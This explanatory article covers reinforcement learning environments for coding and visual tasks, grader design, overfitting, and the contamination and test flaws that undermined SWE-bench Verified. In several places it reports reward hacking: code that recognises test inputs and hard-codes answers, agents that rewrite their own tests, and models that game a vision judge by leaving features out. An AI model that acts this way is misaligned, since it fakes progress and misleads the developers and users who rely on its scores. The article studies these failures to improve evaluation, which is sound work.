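# Reinforcement learning environments for code and visual output, and how AI labs can overfit them

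## How a training environment works and what it means to overfit one

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after a model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Earlier, the scores came mostly from people, or from a second model trained to imitate people's preferences. Barber and Denain, who interviewed builders of training environments for the research group Epoch AI, date the present wave to OpenAI's o1, a model trained on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. Developers have since extended the approach to spreadsheets, slides, web pages and drawings.

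A program that checks answers runs quickly and takes little compute, but it checks only what someone programmed it to check. A test suite may run a repaired function on a few dozen inputs, while the developer wants the function to work on all of them. Training against the suite will usually raise the model's score, but may not improve its skill at repairing code as much. A model overfits an environment when its performance on the environment's tasks, or its score from the grader, improves more than the wider skill they are meant to represent.

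### Tasks, environments, graders and rollouts

Practitioners use the terms "environment", "task", "grader" and "rollout" loosely, and the definitions here closely follow Barber and Denain's. An environment is the set of actions a model can take and whatever determines their effects. A task is one prompt inside an environment, together with a grader, which is the program, test suite or model that scores an attempt. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task.

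In a bug-fixing task, for example, the environment is a software repository frozen at a particular commit (a saved state of the code), with an operating system and tools for reading, editing and running files. The prompt describes the bug. A rollout may include dozens of commands. When it ends, the grader runs the tests. The rollout usually scores 1 if the tests that failed before now pass and the tests that passed before still pass, and 0 otherwise.

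A drawing task needs a simpler setup. The prompt asks for a picture, say a pelican riding a bicycle, in SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics, a text format that describes a picture as shapes and coordinates), and the rollout is a single block of SVG code. *RULER* (2026) describes one grader for such tasks. A program renders the code as a 512-by-512-pixel image on a white background. A vision judge, a model that scores pictures, then receives the image, the prompt and a checklist of six items specific to that prompt. It scores each item between 0 and 1, and the weighted average is the reward.

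### One training step

The standard training method for this work is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A step begins with a batch of tasks. For each task the current model produces a group of rollouts, which differ because the model picks each token (a word or part of one) partly at random. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 rollouts per question; Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give 8 or 16 as the convention. The grader scores every rollout, and the software computes an advantage for each:

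advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO then changes the model's weights to make the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap limits how much one batch can shift the model's probabilities, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy. Older methods trained a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how well an attempt should do. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which takes much less memory and computation.

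Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the bug fix and one passes. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125. The standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The successful rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, about +2.65, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.125)/0.331, about −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero. Every token of the successful rollout receives the same +2.65, including false starts and pointless commands, because the grader scored only the final result.

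If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to reinforce. Bay and Yearick prove that for pass-or-fail rewards the standard deviation sets the strength of the update. With k successes in G attempts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which is 0.5 for four successes in eight, 0.33 for one in eight, and zero when all attempts pass or all fail.

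Hard tasks therefore waste most of the computation developers use on them. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.99⁸, or 92.3%, so only about 8% of groups contain any success. With 64 rollouts, 47% do. This explains why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Easy tasks waste computation too. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for one small Llama model and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. *DAPO* (2025) proposes discarding unanimous groups and sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run, this method produced the fastest learning but required 3.5 times as much sampling.

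Graded scores, such as those from a vision judge, make ties less common but do not eliminate them. *CogEvol* (2026), a system that generates slides and interactive lessons, adds random jitter of up to 0.03 to the advantages so that identical judge scores do not reduce the update to zero, but the jitter is unrelated to which slide was better.

The arithmetic gives an exploit the same credit as a real solution. Suppose the model can't fix the bug, and one rollout in eight passes because its code recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. That rollout receives +2.65, and the seven that tried to fix the bug and failed receive −0.38 each, the same values as if the first had been a real repair. On tasks too hard to solve properly, an exploit may be the only success in the group, in which case it receives all the positive reinforcement.

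### What changes when the output is a picture

Code for a picture or a web page must be rendered, or turned into what a person sees, before anyone can judge the result. *ReLook* (2025), which describes a training method for web pages, points out that unit tests work on text and cannot detect visual defects. The method therefore scores screenshots taken at several moments and gives a reward of zero if any required screenshot is invalid. The share of pages that rendered properly rose from about 40% early in training to about 80% by the end. Rendering also takes time. For CogEvol, producing the images, loading and probing the pages, and judging them took up most of the training time.

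One might hope to skip trial and error here. If every step from the model's weights to the pixels were smooth, calculus would give the change in each weight that brings the picture closer to a target. Ordinary renderers and browsers provide no such derivatives. A differentiable renderer for vector graphics does exist, called DiffVG, but Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, explain why it does not help. DiffVG carries the error in the pixels back to continuous quantities such as the position of a curve. A language model writes SVG as a string of separately sampled tokens, and no infinitesimal step leads from one token to the next, so the derivative stops there. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the finished picture. Rodriguez and colleagues had their model draw each of 32 target images 64 times in every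 training step, rendered all 2,048 attempts, and compared them with the targets. (Their version of GRPO subtracts the group mean and leaves out the division.)

Many different programs can also draw the same picture. A circle can be a circle element or a path made of curves, and shapes that do not overlap can be drawn in any order. A grader that compares the model's code with a reference program will mark down code that draws the picture perfectly but is written differently. It can also give a high score to code whose output is wrong. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows a table whose markup scored 0.92 out of 1 for similarity to the reference, although the rendered table had the wrong header structure and wrong numbers.

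### Three kinds of grader

Graders for visual work differ mainly in what they take as input, and developers often combine them. *GLM-5* (2026), for example, describes a three-level reward for slides: attributes in the markup, properties of the page as it renders, and perceptual features of the resulting image.

Rules that check the source code take the least compute because they need no rendering. They can confirm that the code parses, or that colours and font sizes stay within a permitted range. They can't detect problems that appear only when the page is rendered, such as a heading that wraps onto a second line and covers the paragraph below.

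Measurements of the rendered result catch that. In *AeSlides*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) load each slide in a browser, record the size and position of its elements, and calculate whether the slide has the right proportions, how much of it is empty, whether elements collide, and how far its visual weight is from the centre. Such measurements miss any flaw they weren't designed to detect, so a well-balanced slide full of false statements would get full marks. Some measurements are also coarse. Liu and colleagues show a chart that scored above 0.99 on a common image-similarity measure although its axis, its colour bar and the positions of its bubbles were wrong. The network behind that measure had learned to ignore small shifts, which helps with recognising objects but hides errors that matter in a chart.

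A vision judge can assess qualities that no one knows how to measure, such as whether a drawing resembles a pelican, but it costs more and can miss fine details. Pan and colleagues compared their measurements with three OpenAI models on slides that trained annotators had marked for flaws. For each flaw, the last four columns give the approximate chance that the grader ranks a flawed slide below a sound one. A score of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

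| Grader | Time per slide | Cost of 50,000 slides | Proportions | Empty space | Collisions | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | about 4 s | about $0 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 8 s | about $200 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5-mini | about 10 s | about $30 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-nano | about 12 s | about $6 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

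The comparison somewhat favors the measurements, because Pan and colleagues chose flaws that a program can measure. The judges still did poorly, and training makes such weaknesses matter more. According to *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained only on a vision judge's scores for interactive pages could raise its score by simplifying the page and leaving features out. The CogEvol team uses rules to check whatever has a definite answer and a vision judge for matters of taste. Its judges never rely on the model's own description of what it built.

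### Why the score can rise while quality does not

All these graders produce a proxy reward, a computable score that stands in for the quality the developer wants. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Human judgements were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large reward model (a model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer) play the part of the truth, and called its score the gold reward. Its verdicts on 100,000 pairs of answers supplied the data for much smaller reward models, which served as proxies. They then optimised language models against the proxies and followed both scores. The proxy score went on climbing. The gold score climbed, levelled off and fell. Under reinforcement learning it followed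 the curve

R = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as. The coefficient α governs the early gains and β the rate at which they decay. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a modest reduction in β moves the peak a long way out. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more comparisons also held up better.

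Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes, two of which account for most of the pattern. The milder one is noise. If the proxy score is true quality plus random error, selecting high scores favours answers whose errors happen to be positive, as well as good answers. When quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, only half of the apparent gain is real. This noise makes quality lag behind the score but cannot make it fall. For quality to fall, optimisation has to produce outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. The model may also actively manipulate its grader. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

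More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the gain attainable from optimising against a proxy grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation brings no reliable gain and risks harm. Squaring the number of comparisons raises the maximum gain by a factor of only about 1.4. Both studies concern reward models learned from comparisons. Test suites aren't fitted to preference data, so the curves apply to code graders only by analogy.

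*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), extends the argument to programmatic graders. It argues that any grader reduces a complex aim to a small signal, so very different outputs receive the same score, and optimisation then favours whichever is easiest to produce. For example, a checker of final answers gives a proof and a lucky guess the same score. The survey ranks exploits by what they target, from surface features such as length, through shortcuts in reasoning and the biases of a judge, to the tests and logs themselves. This last class, which includes agents that rewrite the tests meant to check them, is the manipulation that Gao and colleagues expected from stronger models.

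Wang and colleagues call the eventual decline in quality a "structural guarantee", which overstates the evidence. A training run can stop before quality peaks, and a better grader delays the peak. Training on a flawed measure can also help for a while on some tasks. Liu and colleagues used the same image-similarity measure that had missed the wrong axis to train a model to draw charts, and the model's average score on a chart benchmark still rose from 69.6 to 76.1. With a purpose-built judge, it reached 78.0. On table conversion, however, models trained on the flawed measures scored below the supervised baseline.

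### Four things a model can overfit

"Overfitting" can refer to several different failures. *The Training Grounds* (Lee, 2026) breaks an environment into parts, including the distribution of tasks, the grader, and the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, passes it results and sets its limits. A model can overfit any of these three. A developer can also overfit the public benchmark that guided the choice of environment. One can tell these failures apart by changing one element and keeping the others fixed.

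Labs can detect overfitting to the grader by rescoring the same outputs on the same tasks with a method that training never used, such as human raters or additional tests. The sign of overfitting is a training score that rises while the independent score stays flat or falls. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, mentions one in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Some environments have a check built in. OpenEnv's *Environments*, a catalogue of ready-made training environments, lists a debating task whose reward peaks when an answer contains exactly eight marked claims. The task also records four measures that don't affect the reward and serve only to reveal when a model is gaming the format. A second vision judge is a weaker check because it may well make the same mistakes as the first.

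To check whether a model has overfitted to the distribution of tasks, a lab can test it on new tasks with the same grader and harness. New tasks from the same source show whether the model has memorised the old ones, while tasks from a related source, such as repositories in another programming language, show whether it has learned something too narrow. Gao and colleagues treat ordinary overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples. Training on a narrow set of tasks can still improve a model more broadly. *DeepSeekMath* used only questions related to two English benchmarks, one of word problems and one of competition mathematics, for reinforcement learning, and the model also improved on all the other mathematics benchmarks in the evaluation, including Chinese ones.

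A model that has overfitted its harness does worse when the tools have new names, the file-editing commands take a different form, or the limit on turns is tighter, even though the tasks and the grader are the same. The fair comparison is with the same model before reinforcement learning, because a clumsy harness lowers any model's score. If the trained model's score drops much more than the earlier model's when the harness changes, part of its gain was specific to the original harness. Developers can train against this. Lee reports that the developers of one research agent deliberately caused 5 to 10% of its tool calls to fail during training, and that the resulting model performed markedly better with unreliable services.

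Overfitting to a public benchmark is the hardest kind to establish, because the fault may lie entirely in the developer's choices. A model can solve every training task honestly, in any harness, and still be better at the kind of problem that appears in published rankings than at equally hard work that nobody ranks. This shows up as a gap between its scores on the benchmark and on a new test of the same skill with a different design. Contamination, where the training data includes the benchmark's problems or answers, produces a similar gap. New problems made to the benchmark's own recipe can separate the two. A contaminated model does worse on them because it has no answers to recall, while a model whose developer trained towards the benchmark does about as well as before. But those scores also look just like the scores of a model trained on too narrow a set of tasks, so showing that a developer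 aimed at the benchmark requires evidence of how it picked its environments.

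## Bug-fixing tasks built from software repositories, and the fate of SWE-bench Verified

In bug fixing, a broadly useful training set is unusually hard to tell from preparation for a benchmark, because developers build both in almost the same way from the public records of open-source projects. Someone reports a problem (an issue) on a site such as GitHub, and someone else proposes a change to the code (a pull request), which often includes new tests. A maintainer, who helps run the project, reviews the change and merges it into the main version. Each merged fix leaves a description of the problem, the broken code, a solution, and tests that distinguish the broken code from the repaired code.

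### From a merged fix to a graded task

*GLM-5* describes how Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University turned this record into training environments for their model of the same name. They began with a large collection of issues paired with the pull requests that resolved them. They used fixed rules and a language model to select pairs with authentic, well-written issues, then sorted the tasks into bug fixes, new features, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and other work. They also added to each task any requirement that a solution must meet to be consistent with the tests. This was a precaution against tests that check for something the prompt never mentions, a fault that later helped to discredit SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark of this kind.

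The next step is to make the old code run. A commit from years ago may need a particular compiler and outdated library versions. The GLM-5 team used a framework called RepoLaunch, which analyses how a repository is installed, builds a working environment for it and generates the commands to run its tests. Test programs print results in many formats, so a language model also writes a parser that converts the log into a list of tests and outcomes.

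The tests can now run twice, once before the fix and once after it. Those that fail the first time and pass the second are called fail-to-pass tests, and they detect the reported problem. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass both times, detect damage to code that already worked. The GLM-5 team built more than 10,000 such environments from thousands of repositories in nine languages: Python, Java, Go, C, C++, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP and Ruby.

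Environments on this scale break down often enough to affect training. If the machine running a rollout crashes, the grader records a failure, and GRPO would then discourage whatever the model had done, even if it was correct. GLM-5's developers therefore record why each rollout failed and discard those that failed because of the environment. If more than half of a group's rollouts remain, they fill the gaps with copies of the valid ones. Otherwise they drop the whole group.

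### A worked example

Suppose a bill-splitting app has a function, `split_bill`, that takes an amount in cents and a number of people and returns a list of shares. It divides the amount by the number of people and rounds each share down. A user reports that splitting $10.00 between three people gives three shares of $3.33, which leaves out one cent. The user asks for shares that add up to the total and differ by at most one cent.

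The maintainer's fix hands out the leftover cents one at a time, starting at the front of the list, and the pull request adds a test that `split_bill(1000, 3)` returns `[334, 333, 333]`. The project already has a test that `split_bill(900, 3)` returns `[300, 300, 300]`, and another that splitting a bill between zero people raises an error. The new test fails on the old code and the other two pass, while all three pass with the fix. The task therefore has one fail-to-pass test and two pass-to-pass tests. Four attempts at the task might have the following results.

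| What the model's patch does | Fail-to-pass | Pass-to-pass | Reward | Resolves the issue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands out leftover cents one by one from the front | passes | pass | 1 | yes |
| Always adds one cent to the first share | passes | one fails | 0 | no |
| Gives all leftover cents to the first person | passes | pass | 1 | no |
| Hands out leftover cents one by one from the back | fails | pass | 0 | yes |

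The pass-to-pass tests catch the patch that always adds a cent, because it turns an even split of $9.00 into shares of $3.01, $3.00 and $3.00. No test catches the patch that gives all the leftover cents to one person. It splits $10.00 correctly because only one cent is left over, but it wrongly splits $10.01 into $3.35, $3.33 and $3.33. The patch that works from the back of the list does everything the user asked but gets no reward, because the test requires an order that the issue never specified.

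GRPO would reinforce the faulty patch as strongly as the maintainer's solution and would discourage the valid patch. Over thousands of tasks, a model can learn from such rewards to predict which names and order maintainers will expect in their tests and which inputs they will check. This is somewhat useful in real projects, and it also raises the score on any benchmark with similar tests.

### Terminal tasks written by models

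Pull requests only provide tasks that somebody has already done in a repository. To get a wider range of command-line tasks for training, the GLM-5 team had models write them in two ways.

In one pipeline, a language model drafts variations on real software engineering and terminal tasks. An agent turns each draft into a complete task in a standard format called Harbor, with instructions, a container (a packaged, isolated system for the model to work in) and test scripts. Another agent then checks the task against human-written rules: the container must build reliably, the tests must match the instructions, and there should be no easy shortcut. The pipeline produced thousands of tasks, and more than 90% of the containers built correctly.

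The other pipeline starts from web pages about code. A classifier removes pages with little technical content, and the team picks pages that suit a terminal task, balancing topics and difficulty. A coding agent writes a task based on each page and runs Harbor's validation script on it, revising until the task passes. Such a script can confirm that a task is well formed and runs, but it does little to catch tests that measure something other than what the instructions ask. A repository task is at least based on a fix that one person wrote and another accepted.

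GLM-5 scored 56.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark of terminal tasks, in each of two harnesses, so it shows no sign of having overfitted to either one. Its predecessor, GLM-4.7, scored 41.0% in one and 32.8% in the other. When the team corrected some ambiguous instructions in the benchmark, GLM-5's score rose four to five points, about the gap between the best and worst of the three proprietary models in the same comparison.

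### A benchmark in the same format

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 issues from twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives an issue and the repository, and fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests that it never sees grade its solution. Many of the tasks turned out to be vague or unfair, so OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500. OpenAI chose these after software developers reviewed 1,699 of the problems, with three developers reviewing each one. Scores on SWE-bench Verified soon became standard in announcements of new models.

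The GLM-5 team used the same procedure, without the human review, to make its training data. Training a model on ten thousand repository tasks prepares it for SWE-bench Verified whether or not the lab intends that, because the prompts, tools and scoring rule are much the same. Nobody can tell from the finished model what the lab intended. Labs would have a reason to train on such tasks even without the benchmark, because customers pay for models that fix reported bugs.

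GLM-5's results illustrate how hard it is to detect overfitting from scores alone. It solved 77.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 25.8% of a set of backend tasks that Zhipu AI assembled from real projects in six languages, also graded with unit tests. The backend tasks are probably just harder, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar drop, from 80.9% to 26.9%. Compared with GLM-4.7, GLM-5 gained 4.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, 6.6 on a multilingual version and 6.2 on the backend tasks. Overfitting to SWE-bench Verified would tend to produce a larger gain there than on the other two, although high scores have less room to rise, and much else changed between the two models.

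Contamination can also begin before reinforcement learning. In an earlier training stage, GLM-5 was trained on the text of about 10 million issues and their pull requests, roughly 160 billion tokens after filtering. To keep the 500 fixes in SWE-bench Verified out of such a collection, a developer must also find the project copies, release notes and discussions that repeat them.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the score

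In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

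In 49 of these problems, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task, from the Python code checker pylint, is to make a diagram tool read type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a solution that uses any other name fails before the tests start. Another 26 problems had tests that were too wide and checked for behaviour the description left out. One task, from the mathematics library SymPy, came from a pull request that resolved three issues. The tests cover all three, but the prompt describes only one. The other seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

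The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time.

OpenAI's other finding was that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that this parameter was added around version 4.1 or 4.2. To look for more cases, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task and 15 turns to extract them from three other models. All three could reproduce parts of the benchmark. Given little more than a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced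 the description and the exact fix, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

The two faults make each other worse. When a test requires a function name that the task doesn't mention, a model that remembers the fix can pass easily, but any other model needs luck. Once models have solved most of the fair problems, further gains come increasingly from the unfair ones, where memory helps most. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful progress, stopped publishing its own and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels its results page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, "Flawed".

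The case is persuasive, but the size of both problems is uncertain. OpenAI published striking examples of recall but did not estimate how many tasks each model had memorised or how many points this added to its score. GPT-5 had the answers while questioning the other models, so it could have leaked them, although OpenAI used a second judge to screen for this.

The evaluation organisation METR (2026) found a much smaller problem with unfair tests. It showed project maintainers 31 patches that had failed the benchmark's tests, covering 27 issues, and they considered the patch valid for only one issue. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, in problems chosen for their difficulty, whereas METR looked for correct solutions that the tests had rejected. A narrow test does not change a model's score if its patch is wrong anyway. METR's sample is also small, so one case in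 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of tasks were faulty.

### Testing for memory directly

Researchers outside the big labs have tried to measure memorisation by withholding information that a model would need to work out the answer. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only a project's name and the text of an issue, without access to the repository, and asked which file needed to change. The best model, o3, named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On 245 similar tasks from popular projects outside the benchmark, such as NumPy and PyTorch, the best accuracy was in the low to mid fifties.

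Some issues mention the file, which makes the question trivial, so Liang and colleagues also scored the models without those tasks. The best result was still 70% on the benchmark, compared with 47% on the outside projects. Accuracy also fell on newer issues from the benchmark's twelve projects, which suggests that the models had learned the particular tasks in the benchmark and not only the projects.

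There are more innocent explanations for part of this. Someone who has worked on Django for years could often name the right file from a bug report without cheating. Other projects may arrange their files less predictably. OpenAI's reviewers also removed vague issues when they made the Verified subset, so its descriptions should point more clearly to the faulty code than those of an unfiltered set.

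Reproducing a fix word for word is stronger evidence of memorization. Liang and colleagues showed eight models the lines of code that precede a fix, without the issue, and asked them to continue. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly on 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of the tasks. However, models can guess short changes, and this test had no comparison set of unseen fixes to show how often they do. In a related test with comparison sets, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that a fix had modified, asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file, and measured how many five-token sequences matched the real code. For Claude 4 Opus, 34.9% matched on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on outside projects.

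*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that disguises a task without changing the underlying problem. The software rewords the issue, renames the project's files, classes and functions, shuffles the order of definitions within files, and rewrites the code near the bug without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The software translates the model's commands back into the original names before running them, and the usual tests grade the final patch. The disguise should make little difference to a model that understands the code by reading it.

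| Model and tasks | Solved, original | Solved, disguised | Average actions, original | Average actions, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20.5 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46.2 | 99.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51.0 | 92.4 |
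| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 new tasks from SWE-rebench | 17.3% | 17.3% | 15.8 | 17.1 |

Every model did worse on the disguised benchmark. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score fell most, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. The new names caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue had almost no effect. The two models whose actions Chen and colleagues analysed in detail spent more than 80% of their extra actions finding the relevant code. On one Django task, a model took 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 with the new ones, and wrote the same patch both times.

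Renaming might make the code harder for anyone to understand, since `QuerySet` hints at what the class does and `LedgerSuite` is misleading. To check this, Chen and colleagues used 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, taken from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues. On these tasks, disguising the code made no difference to the share solved and increased the number of actions by only 8%, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified.

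This evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110 new tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by about a quarter. A similar drop on the new tasks would be only four or five tasks, which could easily be missed by chance in such a small sample. The few new tasks it solved may also have been ones where the relevant code was easy to find under any name. The result supports the claim that familiarity inflates scores on SWE-bench Verified, but a stronger model and several hundred new tasks would make a much better test.

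Even if the whole effect is real, it shows familiarity with the projects more than memory of the answers. A model that is familiar with Django is more useful to people who work on Django. It has no such advantage in a company's private code, so the benchmark score overstates how well it will do there.

### What a gap between old and fresh tasks can prove

GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of the new SWE-rebench tasks. The model may have remembered some of the older tasks from training, but the new ones may also be harder. Reviewers had removed unclear tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and issues that remain open in a mature project may be harder than those its developers fixed years ago. A single model's scores can't separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty.

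Testing a model trained before either set became public would help separate the effects of difficulty and exposure. If its score fell just as much on the newer tasks, their difficulty would be the likely cause, while a drop only in later models would suggest exposure. This comparison is nearly impossible for SWE-bench Verified because its fixes were public before any model could solve more than a few of its problems. Researchers therefore rely on less direct methods, such as disguising the tasks or testing for exact recall. The results make it very likely that exposure raised scores on SWE-bench Verified, but they don't establish by how much.

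Fresh tasks in the same format, such as those of SWE-rebench, also can't reveal whether a developer trained towards that format. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In its memory tests on Pro, OpenAI found rarer and milder signs of contamination, and no model could recite a complete fix. But Pro uses the same style of grading. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), who work at the coding company Cognition, objected in *Introducing FrontierCode* that both benchmarks measure only whether code works. They also criticised SWE-bench Pro for long prompts that give the model too much guidance.

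### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

In the study where it checked rejected patches, METR also measured how far passing the tests falls short of useful work. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. As a baseline, they also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%.

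After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or failed to solve the problem. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models could do, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would revise the patch after the first review.

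The gap by itself doesn't show overfitting either. That would require test scores to rise faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate. METR found weak evidence of this: the acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and it shrank to 4.1 points, with a margin of error several times as large, when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

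FrontierCode, which Lu and colleagues introduced in June 2026, tries to grade patches by maintainers' standards. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and defined what they would accept. Some criteria, such as passing the tests, are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of all the criteria it meets, including style and readability.

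Several of the checks address weaknesses of ordinary test suites. The grader runs the model's own tests on the original broken code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there can't be detecting the bug. It also limits which files a patch may change and how large the patch may be. For open-ended tasks, a language model adjusts the reference tests to fit the names and error messages in the patch. In the bill-splitting example, this adjustment could let a solution that renamed the function pass, but accepting the extra cent at either end of the list would require a better-designed test. Task authors also had to test their own criteria by writing a lazy solution designed to pass and a valid but unusual one that should not fail.

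One task asks for a function that prints warnings in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output was the same as if every line had gone through the function, so the code would have passed a conventional test. The maintainer treated the split as a blocker because the lines would go to different places if anyone later changed where the function writes.

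In their own analysis, Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts 81% fewer bad solutions than SWE-bench Pro. Outsiders can't easily confirm this because Cognition, which also sells a coding agent, keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. That rules out the kind of public audit that exposed the faults in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page on the second version, labels the benchmark "Not enough info". Using language models to judge code quality also brings back the weaknesses of a learned grader.

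Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, made the tasks larger and the standards stricter. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those of version 1.1, and the tasks now include security patches and performance work. Six models that had scored close together now scored far apart.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
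|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in this comparison but earned less than half of the available marks. SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell furthest, from third place to last. This looks like a clear case of a developer overfitting its own benchmark, and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports a similar contrast. SWE-2 scored 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 89.9%, but 27.3% on the harder Terminal-Bench 4, where GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%.

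The same announcement also gives scores for Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition started its reinforcement learning, and these are evidence against that explanation. Cognition's training added 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 5.8 on Terminal-Bench 4. If it had mainly taught SWE-2 to do well on the older test, the gain should have been larger there, although a model that starts at 88.3% has little left to gain. Kimi K3 already had the wide gap between the two tests, and it had itself undergone extensive reinforcement learning for coding. Its developers may have trained it too narrowly. It may also simply be a weaker model than GPT-6 Astra, with a weakness that didn't show on tests where scores were already near the maximum. That can't explain the results on FrontierCode 1.1, where no model in the table scored above 55%, but larger tasks could still reveal differences between models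 that score similarly on smaller ones.

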